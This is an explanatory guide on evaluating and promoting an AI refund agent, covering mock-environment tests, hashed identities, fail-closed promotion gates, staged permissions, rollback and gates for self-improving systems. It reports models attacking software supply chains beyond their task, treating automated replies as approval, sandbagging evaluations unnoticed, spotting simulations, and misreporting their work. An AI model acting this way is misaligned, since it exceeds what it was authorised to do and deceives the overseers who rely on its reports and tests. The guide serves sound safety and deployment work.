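The shop can test directly whether version 2 can tell the mock environment from production. It gives version 2 a hundred pairs of transcripts, each with one real session and one from the mock, and asks which is real. Guessing would get about 50 right, and would get 59 or more less than 5% of the time. If version 2 scores that high, the shop should look for what distinguishes the mock. A low score is less informative, since a model may do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, Astra could do so without its monitors noticing. The shop can ask a different model the same question, and read both models' explanations for differences it had overlooked.

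### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

A mock environment is more informative when the candidate fails than when it passes. In September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's public release and based on recent incidents in cyber security evaluations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the entire scenario, so no action could reach a real system. AISI gave Astra a difficult security task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. It also switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt.

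Without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people go on to install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5's zero deserves the same caution as any clean result, particularly since Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave that model a smaller set of tests.

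Clearer instructions reduced the attacks but did not end them. OpenAI's system card, from earlier that month, reports 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet and two in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These counts probably come from different runs from the 29.2%, so they are best compared only with each other. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A shop testing version 2 should therefore have its stand-in for the employee refuse some requests, and check that version 2 stops.

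OpenAI had run a similar test, giving models extremely hard security problems and planting a tempting target outside the task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's test, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's result alone would have suggested that Astra was the model that stays within its task. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks in its test does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

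AISI's main reservation is that Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly called parts of their environment simulated. A candidate that attacks whatever it believes to be simulated could make the same mistake and attack a real system.

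AISI could write this test because the incidents had already happened, and OpenAI likewise built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects to scale the method up considerably. However, the method detects failures that resemble known ones, and AISI considers detecting new kinds an unsolved problem.

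## Promoting a candidate and widening its permissions

Suppose version 2 has done well in the mock environment and the shop now wants it to pay real refunds. Promotion takes seven steps:

1. Record exactly what version 2 consists of.
2. Collect test results that version 2 cannot edit.
3. Apply a rule that refuses promotion if any required result is missing.
4. Get a signature from an employee who did not build version 2.
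5. Grant permissions in stages.
6. Watch how version 2 behaves at each stage.
7. Return to version 1 if something goes wrong.

### Fixing the candidate's identity

A name can stay the same while the software behind it changes. In March 2025, attackers pointed the version labels of a build tool at code that stole secrets (Gavrilov and Ylli, 2026, *The Artifact Promotion Control Model*). More than 20,000 software repositories depended on the tool.

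A hash is safer than a name because it depends on the contents. The shop hashes each part of version 2, then hashes the list of results:

identity = H( H(weights), H(adapter), H(prompt), H(tool definitions), H(settings) )

Changing a word of the prompt changes the identity. The shop signs the identity with a private key to show who recorded it. A signed *provenance* record adds where the parts came from, such as the base model and the training data.

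The addresses and credentials of outside services should stay out of this list. Version 2 uses a stand-in for the payments service during tests and the real service afterwards. If the address were part of the candidate, promotion would change the candidate's identity and the test results would no longer apply. Gavrilov and Ylli recommend the same separation for ordinary software, where the same bytes move through every environment and each environment supplies its own settings and secrets. The person who releases the software then doesn't need a production password. They warn that this divides people's duties more than it limits what they are able to do, since deployed code can read whatever its server can read. The deployment step therefore has to verify what it deploys.

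A shop that rents its model from a provider can't hash the weights, but it can ask for a fixed, dated version, hash the prompt and tools, and run the same set of complaints every day to look for changes. The daily test is weaker evidence than a hash of the weights, because a model's replies vary even when the model hasn't changed.

### How Tantular Cyber lost track of a model

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, show how easy it is to test the wrong weights. Their program, Tantular Cyber, scans code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain them in Indonesian. They compared several models on one computer using Ollama, which runs models locally.

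When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it ran an automatic compatibility migration that pointed their names to new weight files. It answered the first requests with the old files and the rest with the new ones. For one model, the new file was byte-for-byte identical to the Tantular weights, the reference in the comparison, so part of the test compared the reference with itself.

The test program recorded the hashes only at the start, so the original report listed files that had not produced all the answers. Ghifiardi and Rachman now check the hashes again after each model's run and treat the affected results as exploratory. They also plan to record a hash with every response and to exclude any run in which a hash changes or is missing.

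They had a similar problem with their published figure that 57% of Tantular's explanations cited only evidence the model had been shown. They can't reproduce it, because they didn't keep the individual outputs and recorded the code version only when the run ended. The shop should store version 2's identity with every recorded action, and compute that identity from the files the server has loaded.

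### A rule that refuses by default

The promotion rule is ordinary code that version 2 cannot reach:

```
may_enter(stage, candidate):
    id = hash(what the server has loaded)
    if id != candidate.recorded_id: return REFUSE
    for test in stage.required_tests:
        result = signed_results.get(id, test)
        if result is missing or too old: return REFUSE
        if result misses test.threshold: return REFUSE
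    if no release owner has signed (id, stage): return REFUSE
    return GRANT(stage.permissions, until = stage.end_date)
```

Such a rule *fails closed*, meaning a lost file or a crashed test leads to a refusal. The permission also has an end date, so version 2 loses access if nobody renews it.

Software that does this already exists. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes pipelines that automatically block a model if it lacks verifiable provenance or misses a safety threshold. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production settings, so there is little evidence on how well the rules work in daily use.

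The shop should set the thresholds before it sees the results. Ghifiardi and Rachman tried a shorter prompt for Tantular, which would count as a new candidate here. The share of explanations that cited only evidence the model had been shown rose from 56% to 72%, but the 72% excludes 8 of 80 cases in which the model cited nothing. Counting those as failures gives 65%. Ghifiardi and Rachman rejected the prompt anyway, under a rule they had fixed beforehand, because the model's repair advice got worse in 12 cases and better in none. Version 2 could improve its score in a similar way by passing every difficult complaint to an employee, so the shop should count those cases as well.

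The employee's signature is required in addition to the test results and cannot replace a missing result. Ghifiardi and Rachman divide the work among four roles. A proposer prepares candidates without production credentials, an operator runs the approved jobs, an independent evaluator keeps the hidden test cases, and a release owner decides. They have not yet run this process. A small shop may not have four people for these roles, but it can at least ensure that whoever built version 2 does not approve it. Approval fatigue should be less of a problem than with individual refunds, because each candidate needs only a few signatures.

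### Permissions in stages

The limits below are hypothetical and assume 200 complaints a day.

| Stage | Limit | Version 2 moves on after | Version 2 goes back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock environment | No access to real systems | 3,000 past complaints with no wrong refund | Any call outside the task |
| Shadow run | Copies of real messages and orders; no action runs | 15 days with no more wrong refunds than version 1 | Any use of a decoy key |
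| Real reads | Live orders of the customer in the conversation; refunds still only recorded | 1,000 conversations with no refused lookup | Any attempt to read another customer's order |
| Small reversible writes | Ten refunds a day of up to £50, paid the next evening | 300 refunds, none of them wrong | One wrong refund, or any attempt to avoid the check |
| Wider writes | Fifty refunds a day of up to £100 | No further stage; the shop renews the permission every three months | Wrong refunds above £200 in a week |

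The stage with small writes is a *canary release*, in which a new version handles a small share of real work before it gets the rest. The shop should pick the customers at random, to compare the two versions fairly, and keep each customer with the same version. Version 2 can pay out at most £500 a day at this stage, or £15,000 over 30 days. If it had the final limits from the start, it could pay out up to £150,000 in the same period. An employee can also look at all ten refunds before the money leaves.

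A canary release mainly finds common failures. If version 2 gets one refund in a thousand wrong, there is only a 26% chance of seeing a mistake in 300 refunds. Fraudsters may not notice version 2 while it handles ten refunds a day, or they may wait until the limit rises before trying to exploit it.

These stages take 50 days after the mock tests, and by then the shop may want to change the prompt. Strictly, changing it creates a new candidate with no test results. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the automated mock tests after every change and to shorten the later stages when only the wording has changed.

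AI developers also stage their releases, though often by audience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. When many people use a model, a few days are enough to find frequent problems, but not problems that take weeks to develop.

### Rolling back

To roll back, the shop revokes version 2's credentials and restarts version 1 from the stored copy. It should not rebuild version 1 from its original instructions. Gavrilov and Ylli cite a study that rebuilt 1,096 container images from their original definitions, and only four came out byte-for-byte identical. A shop that rents its model depends on the provider to keep the old version available.

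Rolling back to version 1 doesn't undo what version 2 did. Version 1 can't unsend an email or recover a refund that a customer has already spent, and it may read notes that version 2 left in shared memory. The shop should therefore label every record with the version that wrote it, and practise a rollback before the canary release.

### When replacement does harm by itself

Promotion can make a system worse even when the world has not changed and nobody has attacked it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small classifiers that sort network connections into attacks and harmless traffic. Companies retrain such classifiers when traffic *drifts*, meaning it no longer resembles the training data.

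One experiment had no drift. A simulated system monitored 100 batches of 128 connections and, after each batch, had a 5% chance of proposing a newly trained replacement. The incumbent had learned from 2,000 examples of each class, and the candidates from either 512 or the same 512 plus another 1,488. The researchers repeated this 30 times on each of three public datasets and compared the results with never replacing the incumbent. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic passed.

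| Dataset | Candidates with 512 examples per class | 512 examples, plus a check before replacement | Candidates with 2,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 points | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Automatic replacement lowered accuracy on all three datasets when the candidates had less training data than the incumbent. When both had the same amount, the average effect stayed within the half-point margin set in advance, though only barely on CICIDS2017. This is expected, since a candidate trained on the same amount of the same kind of data is almost a copy of the incumbent.

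The check accepted a candidate only if it beat the incumbent on 32 newly labelled connections. This recovered most of the loss, whereas giving candidates equal training data required 2,976 more labels for each one. Once the candidates had equal data, the check added no measurable benefit on average.

An unfair comparison can also make a good candidate look bad. On ToN-IoT with drift, automatic replacement lowered the score by 4.95 points when candidates had to use data preparation fitted to the incumbent, but raised it by 1.03 points when each candidate had its own. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested version 2 only with a prompt that employees had tuned for version 1.

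These are controlled experiments with classifiers, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed real traffic in its original order 13 times, and automatic replacement never did worse than keeping the incumbent. In five of these replays, a very cautious statistical gate kept at most 9% of the benefit of replacement, because it rarely accepted a candidate even after the incumbent's accuracy had collapsed. A rule that refuses candidates by default is safe only while the incumbent still works. If version 1 starts paying fraudsters and version 2 isn't ready, employees should handle the shop's refunds instead of either model.

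### Systems that propose their own successors

So far, people have chosen the candidate, but a system that improves itself can submit its own successor. This is becoming less hypothetical. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

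Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a release process for such systems and applies it to a runtime called Antahkarana. A *falsifiable release gate* is a set of automated tests that developers write before they build the feature it covers. Each new release must also pass every earlier gate. Two rules hold throughout:

- There is one path to action. A control component judges each proposed action and, if it allows the action, issues a single-use token for it. No tool acts without a matching token.
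- Automatic changes may make the policy stricter but never looser. A person has to approve any loosening.

Policy A is at least as strict as policy B if B also permits everything that A permits:

Allowed(A) ⊆ Allowed(B)

Under this rule, version 2 could lower its own refund limit from £100 to £80, but an employee would have to approve £120. Replacing a limit of £100 per order with one of £80 per refund would also need approval, because two £80 refunds on the same order would exceed the old limit. Soni's system determines whether each change tightens or loosens the policy without relying on the proposer's description. Proposals can contain only policy rules, so they can't alter the tests used to evaluate them. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies people from 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval.

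Soni argues that these rules make self-improvement safe, because an unattended system can only become more cautious. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No action happens without a token | A program checked all 291 reachable states of a simplified model | The real code behaves like the model |
| The system adopts a successor only after a verified improvement | A program checked all 72 possible inputs to the gate | The tests behind those inputs measure the right things |
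| Injected instructions cause no real action | The system blocked 432 of 432 attacks | New attacks resemble those in the test |
| The control component recognises risky actions | None from the machine check, which leaves out the learned scoring | The scores are accurate |

The machine checks are careful within their scope. When Soni ran the checker on deliberately broken models, it found a four-step way around the token rule, which shows that it can reject a bad design. The attack result is weaker because, by the zero-failure bound, 432 blocked attacks are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.7%, and an attacker who adapts could do better. The paper acknowledges that all the results come from Soni's own tests.

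The token rule also doesn't check whether an action is right, so a refund for an undamaged kettle could still get its token.

Stricter policies can also do harm. A fraudster could stage suspicious requests until the system blocks most honest refunds, and only a person could then loosen the policy. Soni's system tests each proposal on past cases and closes it if the effect differs from the prediction, which should stop some of these changes. But a change that works as predicted can still be a bad idea. For example, notifying people at a risk score of 0.59 sends them more messages, and Claude Code's users paid less attention to each prompt as they received more of them.

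A later release of Antahkarana changes the system's abilities as well as its policy. In one run, a small model adopted a strategy it had proposed itself, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected another candidate that had only become more confident. That is a useful result, but a more capable successor can do more damage under the same policy, and neither of the two rules limits the added damage.

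Repeated proposals also bring back the problem of retesting, because a system that keeps proposing harmful changes will eventually get one through. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, describes gates that share a fixed error budget across all proposals. In a simple version, the first proposal is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the first proposal would then need 368 clean runs and the tenth 988. The extra testing is manageable, but the system's changes also affect the data it is tested on, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when that happens.

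### Release decisions in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Withholding a model limits who can use it, but the company and its evaluators can still run it. During a test, a later model in the line, Mythos 5, published the harmful software package described earlier, so internal use needs its own limits.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about the work it had done. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had never gone beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's own test, so a good result for one version evidently did not guarantee a good result for the next.

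OpenAI never promoted GPT-6.1 Astra to general release. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a new candidate that needed its own evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's December results is encouraging, but those results come from a different test from the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI has also proposed that safety cases covering containment should come before further frontier training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training makes sense because a model can act on real systems long before anyone considers releasing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Bloomberg reports that by mid-November OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. That removes one route out, but a full safety case would also have to cover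 the company's shared internal services and explain how staff would notice if the isolation failed.

### What stays after promotion

Once version 2 reaches the last stage, its refund calls go to the real payments service instead of the stand-in. The shop keeps the mock environment for the next candidate. It also keeps version 2's sandbox, the network rules, the credential broker and the check on each refund, and changes only the limits they enforce.

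The test results justify higher limits because they make frequent mistakes unlikely. Before the canary release, a cautious shop would assume that version 2 might get every refund wrong, which would cost up to £500 a day. After 300 correct refunds, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. If the shop then raises the limit tenfold, to fifty refunds a day of £100 each, ordinary mistakes at that rate would cost about £50 a day on average, less than the £500 it had to allow for at the start.

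But that calculation leaves out fraudsters, who could still take the full £5,000 a day, and far more if the limits were removed. After promotion, version 2 still reads messages from strangers, and its weights are no easier to inspect.

OpenAI likewise added restrictions when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity reports wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that the stricter cyber safeguards may hinder some legitimate security research. The shop will similarly get complaints from honest customers whose refunds exceed the limit. It can send those cases to an employee and use their number to decide whether the next increase is worth the risk.
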